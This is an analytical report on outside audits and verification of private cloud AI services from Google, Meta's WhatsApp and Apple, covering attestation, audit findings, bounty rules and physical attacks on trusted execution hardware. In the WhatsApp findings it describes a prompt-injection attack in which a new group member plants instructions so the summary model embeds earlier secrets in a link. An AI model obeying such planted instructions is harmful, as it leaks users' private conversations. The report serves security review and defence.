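Here Google checks the hardware's signed statement on the phone's behalf, whereas in the usual attestation sequence the user's device checks it directly. The phone encrypts its data with a public key built into Google's software. A Google key store holds the private key and uses it only for a frontend server that presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after verifying the server's attestation. Because all these components belong to Google, Anderson and colleagues conclude that a rogue administrator should not be able to read users' data, but Google "as a whole organization" could, for instance by having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to an altered server that sends copies elsewhere.

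They call this power unavoidable, because the model must process the text unencrypted on a chip that Google built, and they know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google has not adopted. The argument holds for the chips, since whoever designs a chip can hide a channel in it. It is weaker for Borg Prime. If phones checked the attestation themselves, against fingerprints signed by an outside company, a fraudulent token alone would not be enough. WhatsApp's app already worked roughly that way when NCC Group reviewed it earlier in the year, and Google says in its reply to the audit that it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

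Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the Google work between April and September 2025. They spent 21 of those days on the architecture, 20 on the encryption library and the links between servers, 44 on the remaining components, and 15 on writing and reviewing the public report. The team worked remotely and had documents, directions to the relevant code, and a chat channel to Google's engineers.

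The consultants' access was uneven. They wanted to confirm that a crashing program would not leave behind a copy of its memory, which could contain users' data, but they lacked permission to look at Google's systems. Google's staff instead crashed three programs during a screen share and showed that no copy appeared. The consultants also gave a "light-touch" review to more than 370 internal services that the programs could contact, but some of the links they received did not work. They could not confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data. Anderson and colleagues describe their coverage as "full" in one place and "reasonable" in another, and "reasonable" is more accurate given these gaps.

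The auditors reported 11 findings, of which three were rated medium severity, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, which threatens the service but not anyone's privacy. The third concerns anonymity. The issuance server signs a phone's token without seeing its contents, so Google cannot later use those contents to match the token to the phone. Google might still match them by timing. If only one phone is using the service, and a request reaches the model just after that phone contacts the issuance server, Google can infer that the phone sent the request. Someone who often uploads very large documents could also stand out over several weeks.

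Anderson and colleagues consider timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, partly because a lone insider could try one with little chance of detection. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported that Google had deemed the problem low risk. Google replies that the risk is theoretical and that the traffic of many users adds enough noise to hide any one of them. Whether there is enough noise depends on how many people use the service at once, and the audit does not give that figure.

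All 11 findings have the status "Reported". Google wrote that it was working on them, and NCC Group's report records no retest.

### Private Processing

Meta's auditors examined Private Processing mainly through message summaries, which condense a batch of messages, such as an unread group chat, when the user taps a button. The descriptions of the system come from *Security and Privacy Assessment* by Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) for NCC Group, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) for Trail of Bits.

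| Stage | What happens there | What the auditors examined | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp app | The app gets an anonymous token and packs up the messages with the senders' display names | Relevant iOS and Android code (both firms) | Attacks on the app's build process, which NCC Group did not consider in depth |
| Relay run by Fastly | The relay hides the user's internet address from Meta | Meta's use of the relay protocol | Fastly's own software and procedures |
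| Meta's gateway | The gateway removes an outer layer of encryption | Meta's use of the relay protocol | |
| Orchestrator, in a TEE | The server decrypts the messages and passes them to the models | Code and configuration (both firms), plus tests with tampered host software (Trail of Bits) | AMD's firmware |
| Summary model and guard model, in TEEs with Nvidia chips | One model writes the summary, the other checks it against Meta's standards | Code, configuration and prompts | Nvidia's firmware and much of the open-source model software |

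The app verifies the attestation and refuses to connect if the check fails. It compares the software's fingerprint with a value signed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Neither firm examined Cloudflare's systems.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, mostly reading source code. Six Trail of Bits consultants worked 12 engineer-weeks between February 3 and February 28. The consultants had the source code, the documents and working machines. They assumed the attackers were Meta insiders with physical access and plenty of time, but did not try any physical attacks themselves.

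Both companies depend on an outside relay to hide who sent a request. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contractual duties to Meta but not to WhatsApp's users, whose only protection is the risk to those firms' reputations if anyone discovered collusion. In the Google audit, Anderson and colleagues suggest that a court order is the most likely reason Google and a relay company would combine their records.

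### Findings and repairs

| | NCC Group on Google | NCC Group on WhatsApp | Trail of Bits on WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Informational | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 11 | 21 | 28 |
| Status in the final report | All "Reported" | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved |

heise online's *Writing Help* added the two WhatsApp totals and reported 49 vulnerabilities. The real number of distinct flaws is lower, because the firms often found the same thing. They did not always give it the same weight.

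When a protected virtual machine started, for example, the host computer gave it extra files, including one that set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. The attestation fingerprint did not cover this file, so Meta's staff could have changed it without the user's phone detecting this. Bakos Lang and colleagues were concerned about altered network addresses and rated the problem as low severity. Hess and colleagues list what appears to be the same weakness as a way to compromise the whole virtual machine. Some environment variables on Linux make a program load additional code, so this more serious assessment is probably the better one. Meta now accepts only variables on a fixed list, each at most 50 characters long and free of characters with special meanings. NCC Group checked the fix on April 11, 2025, and Trail of Bits also counts its finding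 as resolved.

A second weakness was that old attestations could be replayed. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), attestations from Meta's servers contained neither a timestamp nor the random value from the client that prevents replays, so an attacker who once stole a server's key could have kept impersonating that server. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists this as high severity. NCC Group found a related problem in that the servers changed their keys every five minutes but issued certificates valid for a year. It rated this low severity because its consultants had found no way to steal a key. Meta cut the certificates' life to ten minutes and later tied each one to a random value from the phone.

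The most unusual finding is an attack that exploits the language model. WhatsApp lets people join a group without seeing its earlier messages. A new member could post instructions for the model to put a link in its summary, with secrets from the earlier conversation in the web address. If a longstanding member tapped the link, the secrets would go to the new member's server. NCC Group rated this finding low, and Meta stopped summaries from displaying clickable links.

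The severity ratings deserve less trust than the findings. Trail of Bits reported eight high-severity flaws after about 60 working days, while NCC Group reported none after 115. As in the Kubernetes audit, NCC Group gave flaws lower ratings if they were hard to exploit, whereas Trail of Bits assumed from the start that the attacker was a powerful insider. If Meta had hired only NCC Group, it could have truthfully announced that an independent audit of Private Processing found no high-severity flaws.

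A finding marked "Fixed" can still leave some risk. NCC Group found that the app never checked the date on Cloudflare's signatures, so Meta, or someone who had broken into its machines, could have kept using an old software image with known security holes indefinitely. Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that comparable certificates commonly have a limit of about one week. Meta set the limit at 90 days, and NCC Group marked the finding as fixed. The new limit is much better than none, but an image with a known hole could still pass this check for almost three months.

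Meta accepted four of NCC Group's findings as risks. It left the servers' private keys unencrypted inside the virtual machine, reasoning that the keys are short-lived, and did not stop observers from learning a message's length from its encrypted size. It also accepted that several model-serving libraries lacked standard protections against memory attacks, although it replaced its own serving program with a widely used open-source one. In February, Trail of Bits had found models stored as pickle files throughout these servers, but by NCC Group's retest in April, the models were in safetensors format.

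The one finding that NCC Group marked "Not Fixed" matters more than its low rating suggests. The app accepted attestations from any genuine AMD chip, including chips that Meta had never owned. An attacker who extracted the signing key from one such chip and also broke into Meta's gateway could have posed as the service. Bakos Lang and colleagues call hardware attacks infeasible "as long as transparency logs include device IDs", but at the April retest the logs did not yet include them. Meta replied that it now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. NCC Group thought this plan would solve the problem if Meta carried it out, but no retest has confirmed that Meta did.

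Trail of Bits checked the fixes in April and again in May, spending five engineer-days in total. After the second check, two of its eight high-severity findings were only partly resolved. Eight other findings remained unresolved, all of them low-severity or informational.

### What the companies told the public

Google's *Private AI Compute Technical Brief* links to NCC Group's report and states that an external auditor "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". The published audit names no such guidelines. NCC Group measured the system against Google's own privacy goals, found 11 problems and retested none of them. The audit excluded the phone apps and the AMD platform on which three of the servers depend. The most important omission from Google's statement is the auditors' view that Google as a whole could still read the data. Google does describe the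 audit as a first step towards deeper outside verification. It also limits its claim to the "system design", which is fair because the architecture was one of the things NCC Group covered best.

Meta announced Private Processing on April 29, 2025, one day after Trail of Bits delivered its first report on the repairs and almost a month before the second check. Meta presented the announcement as an early look and wrote that independent researchers would be able to "continuously verify" the system. The audits support a weaker claim. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machines from public source code, which makes it difficult for the public to confirm what the software does. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that only researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement would see the guard model and the instructions given to the models. Everyone else would get only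 fingerprints of this material, which reveal nothing about its content.

The two firms also disagree about the public record of approved software. Trail of Bits says it validated that Meta must register this software in a public append-only ledger, from which nobody can quietly remove an entry. NCC Group wrote that the system did not appear to use such a ledger, only signed files on Cloudflare's server, and called Meta's terminology "slightly misleading". The firms may have seen different versions. Researchers would need to know which firm is right to determine whether Meta ever served different software to one group of users.

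Trail of Bits also found that the servers running the language models did not verify the attestation of their Nvidia chips, which process the messages. It recommended a separate review once Meta had finished that part. Meta's promise covers the messages' whole path, including these chips, but in February 2025 the auditors could not yet confirm that it held there.

The service has also grown. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes a web search feature in which the system generates a search query. NCC Group reviewed the virtual machines only for summaries, when they had no network access beyond one controlled channel. Its conclusions about data leaving the system may still hold, but a feature that sends queries out needs its own review.

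### The client's choice of firm and scope

An audit that the client pays for can establish a good deal. Hess and colleagues found no indication that user data was available to Meta during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. They had the source code and could run the servers on tampered hosts, access that almost nobody outside Meta could get without a contract. The audits also improved the system, as the two firms confirmed 32 repairs between them, some to the same flaws.

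The usual objection to commissioned audits is that the client chooses the firm and the scope, and the firm has reason to keep the client happy. NCC Group's *Reports*, a list of its published work, includes reviews for WhatsApp in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and for Google in 2024 and 2025. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Google Confidential Space describes another Google job from spring 2025. Five of the eight people who wrote the WhatsApp report also worked on the Google one. Anderson and colleagues mention a document called "NCC Code audit RFP", which suggests that Google wrote a request for proposals, but they don't say whether any other firm received it. For Kubernetes, by contrast, the losing bids' scores are public.

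NCC Group praises the client's efforts in both reports, and its remark about commercially reasonable safeguards is generous to Google. But it also wrote that Google can read the data if it decides to, and that only Google and the auditors Google admits can verify whether the system has been compromised. An auditor bent on pleasing Google is unlikely to have written either. The scope of the audits is a stronger worry, because the client decides which questions are off limits, and even auditors with integrity can't make up for that.

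Defenders of commissioned audits reply that a full published report lets others judge both the firm and the scope. This argument is fairly strong for WhatsApp, because NCC Group's 76-page report gives code extracts and the retest date for each finding, along with Meta's response where it declined to act. An expert can disagree with a rating, as the environment variables show. The argument is weaker for Google, because the 26-page public report summarises private ones. Outsiders can see what NCC Group left out, but most findings have too little detail for them to judge the severity.

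Publication also doesn't address audits that a company commissions and then keeps private. Hiring two firms, as Meta did, is a better safeguard against a lenient or unlucky auditor, though the company still chooses both.

CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference Pre-Launch Audit Uncovered Critical Flaws* (2026) says that Meta addressed all the identified issues before release. But the Trail of Bits report, a copy of which CyberInsider hosts, lists four findings as partly resolved and eight as unresolved in the table on its ninth page.

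## Apple's Private Cloud Compute as an open verification challenge

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) has much the same aim as Google's and WhatsApp's cloud AI services, but anyone can download its server software and test Apple's privacy claims. PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, when they need a larger model than the device can run. Apple announced PCC in June 2024 and invited researchers to verify its claims on October 24, offering rewards of up to $1 million for disproving them. Outside auditors and selected researchers had already received the verification tools, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

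### The claims and the material for testing them

Apple's original announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists five requirements for the service. Outsiders can at least partly test whether the service meets each one, using material Apple has published.

| Claim | What Apple promises | What an outsider can use to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, even in logs | Software images, the research environment, source code of the log filter |
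| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, without relying on outside components such as load balancers | Security guide, software images |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff have no special way in, even during an outage | Software images, which should contain no remote shell or debugging tools |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system | Security guide, source code of the program on the user's device |
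| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can confirm that the servers run the software they inspected | Public log of releases, source code for attestation, tools for checking the log |

The Virtual Research Environment runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Testers can download a release, start it, send prompts to demonstration models, and modify or debug the software. They can also look for traces of a prompt after the model answers. Apple adapted the kernel and the start-up process for the virtual machine, but says the programs above the kernel run exactly as they do on a real server.

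The software images and research environment that Apple provides suit some claims better than others. A tester can search an image for a remote shell, but non-targetability depends on Apple's load balancers and on a relay that another company operates, and the research environment reproduces only a server. Apple says that outsiders can audit the load balancers' choices statistically. Trail of Bits doubts this in *PCC* (2024), a review published days after the announcement, because an attacker who controlled both a server and the load balancer should be able to fake the statistics unless somebody collected them from the network itself.

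Apple has published the source code of only certain components, under a limited-use licence. Researchers have to work out what the rest do from the compiled programs. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that such disclosures vary greatly in quality. Intel, for example, publishes the source code of the software modules behind TDX, its technology for protected virtual machines, and outsiders can reproduce the builds.

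### How the log and attestation work together

Attestation alone would let a phone identify a server's software, but Apple could still approve a secret version and tell phones to accept it. The public log is there to prevent this:

1. Apple measures all the code in a new release and enters the measurements in a public append-only log.
2. Apple publishes the software images within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first.
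3. The user's device runs the usual attestation check on each server, with the log as its list of approved software, and encrypts the request only for servers that pass.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) examines whether PCC can prove that Apple does not use certain images for learning. It writes m(B) for the measurement of a server's software B and *L* for the log. The device sends nothing unless the log contains that measurement, or m(B) ∈ *L*.

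If Apple altered the server software to copy one person's prompts, the software would have a new measurement. Phones would not use the server unless Apple logged that measurement, and anyone could see the log entry. Apple would then have to publish the incriminating software image or visibly break its promise to do so. The log makes such an attack hard to hide, though Apple could still carry it out. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that users can also look at the transparency logs on their own devices.

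The 90-day allowance weakens this protection. Phones accept a release once it is in the log, so a new version could process prompts for up to three months before any outsider could read it. By the time researchers found a problem, Apple might already have replaced the release, although the log entry would remain.

### What outsiders must still take on trust

Apple designs the chips, certifies the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. Trail of Bits warned in 2024 that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple certified a fake server, that server could falsely attest that it was running a logged release, and the phone could not detect the deception.

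To reduce this risk, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, inspects the server again when it reaches the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process. The server gets a certificate only after these steps. The public cannot repeat these checks, so Apple commissioned an independent examination of them. In its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), the accounting firm EY gives its opinion that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part whenever Apple issues certificates, and every server must pass five checks.

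EY did not test the physical security at data centres run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and it gave no opinion on the AI service. Apple hosts EY's report on its website, but under the notice at the front, only a few named groups, such as Apple's business customers, may rely on it. The general public therefore has little recourse if the part of PCC it can't inspect turns out to be flawed.

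No cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a prompt it has read. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* explains that deletion depends on the server's software, so someone still has to study that software.

Researchers also have more to study than in 2024. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded the security guide's table of contents in July 2026. The contents include analysis of home security video, image generation, speech synthesis and an agent that holds conversations with "bounded cross-request state". Apple promised in 2024 to retain no user data after returning a response. The agent may still comply if Apple counts a whole conversation as one request, but a tester would need to know how Apple counts requests before deciding whether it had broken that promise.

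In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, this version uses Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. At least two independent vendors provide the basis for attesting any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. This is better than having Apple vouch for everything, and it compares well with ordinary cloud services. *SoK* (2025), a survey of protected virtual machines in public clouds, found that most providers still ask customers to rely on them for attestation. Google Cloud says that it and Apple have also built open-source host software for the service, so outsiders may be able to read parts of the Google version that they can't read in Apple's.

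Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It also said the Google version would move gradually towards full protections during a summer preview, which made it hard to know which claims applied on a given day. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple will give researchers access to live servers in research mode through its bounty programme. That would let them test real hardware, which the virtual machine does not allow.

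### Rewards and rules

Apple pays rewards for reporting flaws in Private Cloud Compute (PCC) through its general bounty programme, Apple Security Bounty. The table below lists the maximum reward amounts. The trust boundary it refers to encloses the validated servers that may decrypt requests.

| What the researcher demonstrates | Where the attack starts | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Running arbitrary code with any permissions | Remote | $1,000,000 |
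| Access to a user's request data, or sensitive information about the requests, outside the trust boundary | Remote | $250,000 |
| Access to request data or other sensitive information about the user, outside the trust boundary | A privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that attestation does not cover | A privileged position on the network | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure of data | A deployment or configuration error | $50,000 |

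Apple still offers the same five reward amounts for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) as it did in 2024. It originally described these rewards as comparable to those for the iPhone's operating system. In October 2025, Apple doubled its top award for attacks on devices from $1 million to $2 million but left the top PCC award at $1 million. It also offers bonuses for flaws in beta software and for defeating Lockdown Mode, a restrictive setting for people at risk from spyware, but neither bonus applies to PCC. A researcher who could attack either system now has a financial reason to choose the iPhone.

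To qualify, a researcher must be the first to submit a complete report with a reliable way to reproduce the flaw. Apple's guidelines say the stated rewards also require a working exploit against the latest software. Former Apple employees must wait 18 months after leaving. Apple may stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit ineligible ones, including AI-generated findings that no human has validated.

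Apple also excludes flaws in third-party hardware, software and services from its bounty. This exclusion mattered less when PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. The general rules leave it unclear whether Apple would pay for the discovery of a flaw in an Nvidia chip that exposed a PCC prompt in a Google data centre.

Under Apple's *Terms and Conditions*, researchers who want the reward must tell only Apple about a flaw until Apple has released an update and published a security advisory. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days, but it sets itself no deadline. Afifi-Sabet's *Apple’s new iPhone bug-hunting scheme branded a “poison pill”* reported that researchers objected to similar terms in 2020, when a programme that lent special iPhones to researchers also set no disclosure deadline. The critics pointed to Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, which gives companies 90 days before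 disclosing a flaw because a deadline encourages faster repairs.

### Flaws that researchers have published

Researchers at Ohio State University found that an attacker could steal a user's access to Apple Intelligence and use it on another device. They demonstrated the attack on macOS 26.0, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026). An Apple device proves it is genuine and receives a long-lived token, which it exchanges for tokens that each authorise one request. The Mac stored both kinds as readable text in its keychain, the system's store for passwords and keys. Malware could copy them if the user clicked "Allow" on a routine-looking prompt.

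The researchers sent requests from one Mac until the service banned it for the day, then imported another user's tokens and regained access at once. They could also use up a victim's daily allowance without sending any prompts. Apple had deliberately not tied tokens to devices, since that would make users easier to trace, so the servers could not distinguish a stolen token from a legitimate one. The servers had code to check the long-lived token, but Apple had left it switched off. Apple awarded a bounty for the flaw, CVE-2025-43509. None of the attacks exposed anyone's prompts, and Apple's five claims do not include guaranteed availability, so the finding is stronger evidence about abuse of the service than about privacy.

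A flaw found by Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, bears more directly on the claims. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced on July 31 that Apple had paid him $150,000 for it. When a PCC server starts, a program called darwin-init installs sealed bundles of Apple software with full administrator rights. According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, the program checked only the first few bytes of a download to decide whether it was such a bundle. An ordinary archive could get past this check, and darwin-init then unpacked it without checking where the files would go.

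Selmanaj gave his files names that made the program write them outside the intended folder. An archive with only malicious files would have stopped the server from starting, so he packed them alongside a genuine Apple bundle. One of his files turned on a log-collection service and sent its output to his own machine. He then sent AI requests to the server and could see in the logs which app had made each request, what kind of task it was, and how many tokens, or fragments of text, the prompt and answer contained.

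The researcher never obtained the text of a prompt, and he worked only in Apple's research environment. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) adds that a real attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network. Apple rated the flaw, CVE-2026-20685, 6.5 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in release 5E290.3. Clubic wrote that the mistake was enough to break Apple's promise of iPhone-level privacy. The evidence supports that claim for information about requests, but not for their contents.

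More troubling, Selmanaj found no difference between an altered server and a clean one in the attestation fields he could inspect. Attestation covered the installed software but apparently missed a configuration file that changed what the software did. WhatsApp's auditors had found a similar gap the year before, in which the host computer could supply settings that the fingerprint did not cover. A phone would presumably have trusted the altered PCC server, even though the server was sending its logs to an outside party. Apple had promised that only approved logs could leave a server, so part of the claim about privileged access failed, at least in the research environment.

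It is hard to judge how thoroughly outsiders have searched PCC. In October 2025 Apple said it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, but this covers its whole bounty programme. Apple gave no separate figure for PCC, and there is none in its bounty categories, guidelines or terms. The published flaws could have come from a handful of attempts or from hundreds.

### The parts of a verification challenge

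A good verification challenge should help outsiders judge the claim being tested, whether or not anyone breaks the system. It needs seven parts: a claim that testing could disprove, a fixed version of the system, a test environment, a rule for what counts as success, an independent judge, legal protection for testers and a duty to publish the results.

Apple's claim that its Private Cloud Compute servers contain no remote shell is much better than a claim that the service is secure, which is too vague to disprove, because finding one shell would refute it. The claim must also refer to a fixed version, or the builder can answer every failure by saying that the tester used the wrong one. Apple's transparency log meets this need by identifying each release by its measurements. Apple's bounty requires that a flaw affect the latest software, which makes sense for a bounty but is hard on a researcher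 who has spent months studying a release that Apple then replaces.

The research environment gives testers the place they need to attack the system without endangering real users, and Selmanaj's finding shows that it is good enough to expose serious mistakes. Builders of such environments should state how they differ from the real system, as Apple does, because testers may miss flaws in the parts that differ.

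A bounty program's rule for success should let the researcher and the company agree on what happened before they discuss money. For its device platforms, Apple has introduced Target Flags, hidden values that a researcher can obtain only by reaching a certain level of control. PCC is not on Apple's list of platforms that support them, so PCC researchers depend more on how Apple interprets phrases such as "sensitive information". Even the device rules can be unclear. One writer in *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* could not work out what Apple meant by bypassing Gatekeeper, its check on downloaded apps, "with no user interaction", since Gatekeeper seems to act only when a user opens something.

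No independent party judges reports about PCC; Apple decides whether a report qualifies and how much to pay, at its "exclusive discretion". A researcher can ask for a reassessment within three weeks, but the request goes back to Apple. Apple has a reasonable case for controlling the payments, but an outside panel could still decide whether a privacy claim has failed. Some of the evidence might have to stay confidential until Apple had repaired the flaw, and the panel could work under that restriction.

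Apple offers testers some legal protection. Its licences normally forbid people to decompile or modify its software, but it promises not to treat these acts as a breach if they were part of good-faith research under the bounty and the researcher reported the results responsibly, or meant to. This promise covers only Apple's licences. Researchers must still obey all applicable laws, and the terms don't rule out a lawsuit by Apple under, for example, laws against computer intrusion. The promise also depends on following the bounty's other terms, so a researcher who published before a fix could lose this protection along with the reward, even though researchers in a dispute with Apple over publication are the most likely to need it.

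Apple has not committed to publishing the outcomes of the challenge. It issues advisories for flaws it has fixed and credits the researchers, but readers also need to know how many reports it received, how many it rejected and why. An unclaimed reward is hard to interpret without a record of serious attempts. Apple could publish annual totals of reports received and rejected without naming anyone or revealing an unfixed flaw.

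### What a smaller project could do

A small open-source project could meet most of these conditions without Apple's budget. Suppose a program confines an AI agent to one folder on a computer, and its maintainers claim that under the default settings the agent cannot write a file anywhere else. They name one version of the code and provide a ready-made virtual machine for testing it. To win, a tester must get the agent to create a file outside the folder, and the file must contain a random number that the judge has just supplied. The judge is a maintainer from an unrelated project.

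Legal protection is simpler in this case because an open-source licence already lets people read and modify the code, and the testers use their own machines. The maintainers would need to promise testers separate legal protection only if they also invited attacks on a server they run. They could publish every properly documented attempt, including failures, with the time spent and the methods.

Attracting skilled testers would be the main difficulty. A project with no prize money might get two casual attempts in a year, and it should disclose that. It could also invite named assessors to review particular parts of the code and publish what each one covered, so that somebody at least checks the dull parts. Prize hunters have little reason to spend a week on an installer, yet the flaw Selmanaj found was in the program that installs software when a PCC server starts.

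## Attacks that fall outside the vendor's scope

The private AI services at Google and WhatsApp rely on AMD processors to keep administrators from accessing users' data, and the services' auditors took those processors largely on trust. In September and October 2025, academic groups published three attacks on this kind of hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to a server. Intel and AMD did not dispute the results but declined to treat them as flaws, because both companies had already excluded physical attacks from the protections they promise.

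### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In all three attacks, the attacker opens a server and fits an interposer, a small device that sits between the memory modules and their slots. The processor encrypts what it sends to memory, so the attacker handles only encrypted data, but the attacks still work. They affect Intel's SGX, which protects selected parts of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

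| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX) and AMD chips (SEV-SNP), with DDR4 memory | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX), with DDR4 memory | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX), AMD Zen 5 EPYC (SEV-SNP), with the newer DDR5 memory |
| Access | The motherboard, plus control of the server's software | The server's memory modules | The server's memory modules, plus control of its operating system |
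| Equipment | Under €50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Promise that failed | Mainly integrity: the attacker could alter protected memory, and also read it | Confidentiality: the attacker obtained secret keys, including attestation keys | Confidentiality: the attacker obtained secret keys, including Intel attestation keys |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed it with the University of Birmingham. Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) gives the cost of WireTap, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of the equipment used in the third attack. People who build services on TEEs had often argued that such attacks need expensive laboratories. *TEE.fail* cites an earlier estimate of $170,000 and shows that hobbyists could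 do the same work with secondhand instruments.

The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory, which in simplified form is:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

where E is the encryption function. As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can gradually learn which ciphertext stands for which value, and an old ciphertext still decrypts properly if someone puts it back. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted this, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending TEEs, because its encryption also used a value that changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up such protection to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption engine in existing chips.

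### What a stolen attestation key does to an AI service

In the usual attestation sequence, a user's device accepts any statement that carries a valid signature from a certified chip. Someone who steals the signing key can produce such a statement on an ordinary server, with the approved software's measurement and the user's random number in it. The statement passes the device's checks, so the device encrypts the prompt and sends it to a machine whose owner can read everything. The WireTap researchers say an attacker can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Requiring the latest security patches would not have helped, since Chuang and colleagues took keys from machines that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date.

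The attacker needs to open only one server, which they could buy. The key stolen from it then works on any computer. Guards and cameras at a data centre therefore don't protect its customers from an imitation server elsewhere, unless the customers' devices reject machines outside that data centre.

On AMD's chips, the TEE.fail researchers stole signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which is less serious than stealing the chip's attestation key. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. NCC Group's one unfixed finding on WhatsApp, that the app trusted any genuine AMD chip, concerned the danger of stolen attestation keys.

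An impostor must still get the user's data to its own server. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden suggests that attestation does little to prevent this. His team tested seven ways of binding an attestation to an encrypted connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). With all seven, a user could verify a legitimate server and still end up encrypting data for a malicious one. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

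Chuang and colleagues also tried their attack on two AI applications that used Nvidia graphics chips, one of them a chat interface for a language model. Both were built on Phala Network's software for TDX virtual machines. The researchers forged the Intel attestation and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The checks passed, although the workloads ran without any TEE protection. The Nvidia attestation was genuine, and the researchers do not claim to have taken a key from an Nvidia chip. But because the Intel attestation was forged, the user had no reliable evidence that the Nvidia chip was attached to the server receiving the prompts.

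### The vendors' position and the researchers' reply

In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a recognised vulnerability, because it had stated these limits in 2021. Intel took the same position on the newer chips in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), on Battering RAM, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), on TEE.fail, that it would not release fixes because its published threat model excludes these attacks.

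Chuang and colleagues report the positions of Intel and AMD but give none for Nvidia. The terms for Nvidia's confidential computing product let the company revoke attestation results, and businesses that build on the product must promptly tell their customers when it does. Revocation might not have helped here, because the attestation the researchers reused was valid for the computer it came from.

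A vendor's response can depend more on the method of attack than on the harm to the customer. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack in which a cloud host uses malicious start-up firmware to read protected memory and forge AMD attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD issued a CVE and firmware updates. A report forged using a circuit board does the same harm to the customer.

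The KU Leuven group and its partners, now including Google and ETH Zurich, reported another physical attack in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a $159 device to make the processor accept old data as current. On Intel TDX, the researchers read another customer's protected memory and passed off a virtual machine they controlled as a trusted one. Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

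De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that vendors sell confidential computing, the industry's name for computing inside TEEs, as protection even from the cloud provider. Installing the device requires brief physical access, only once, and the attack then runs entirely in software. A rogue technician could install it, someone could tamper with the server during shipping, or a government could compel access.

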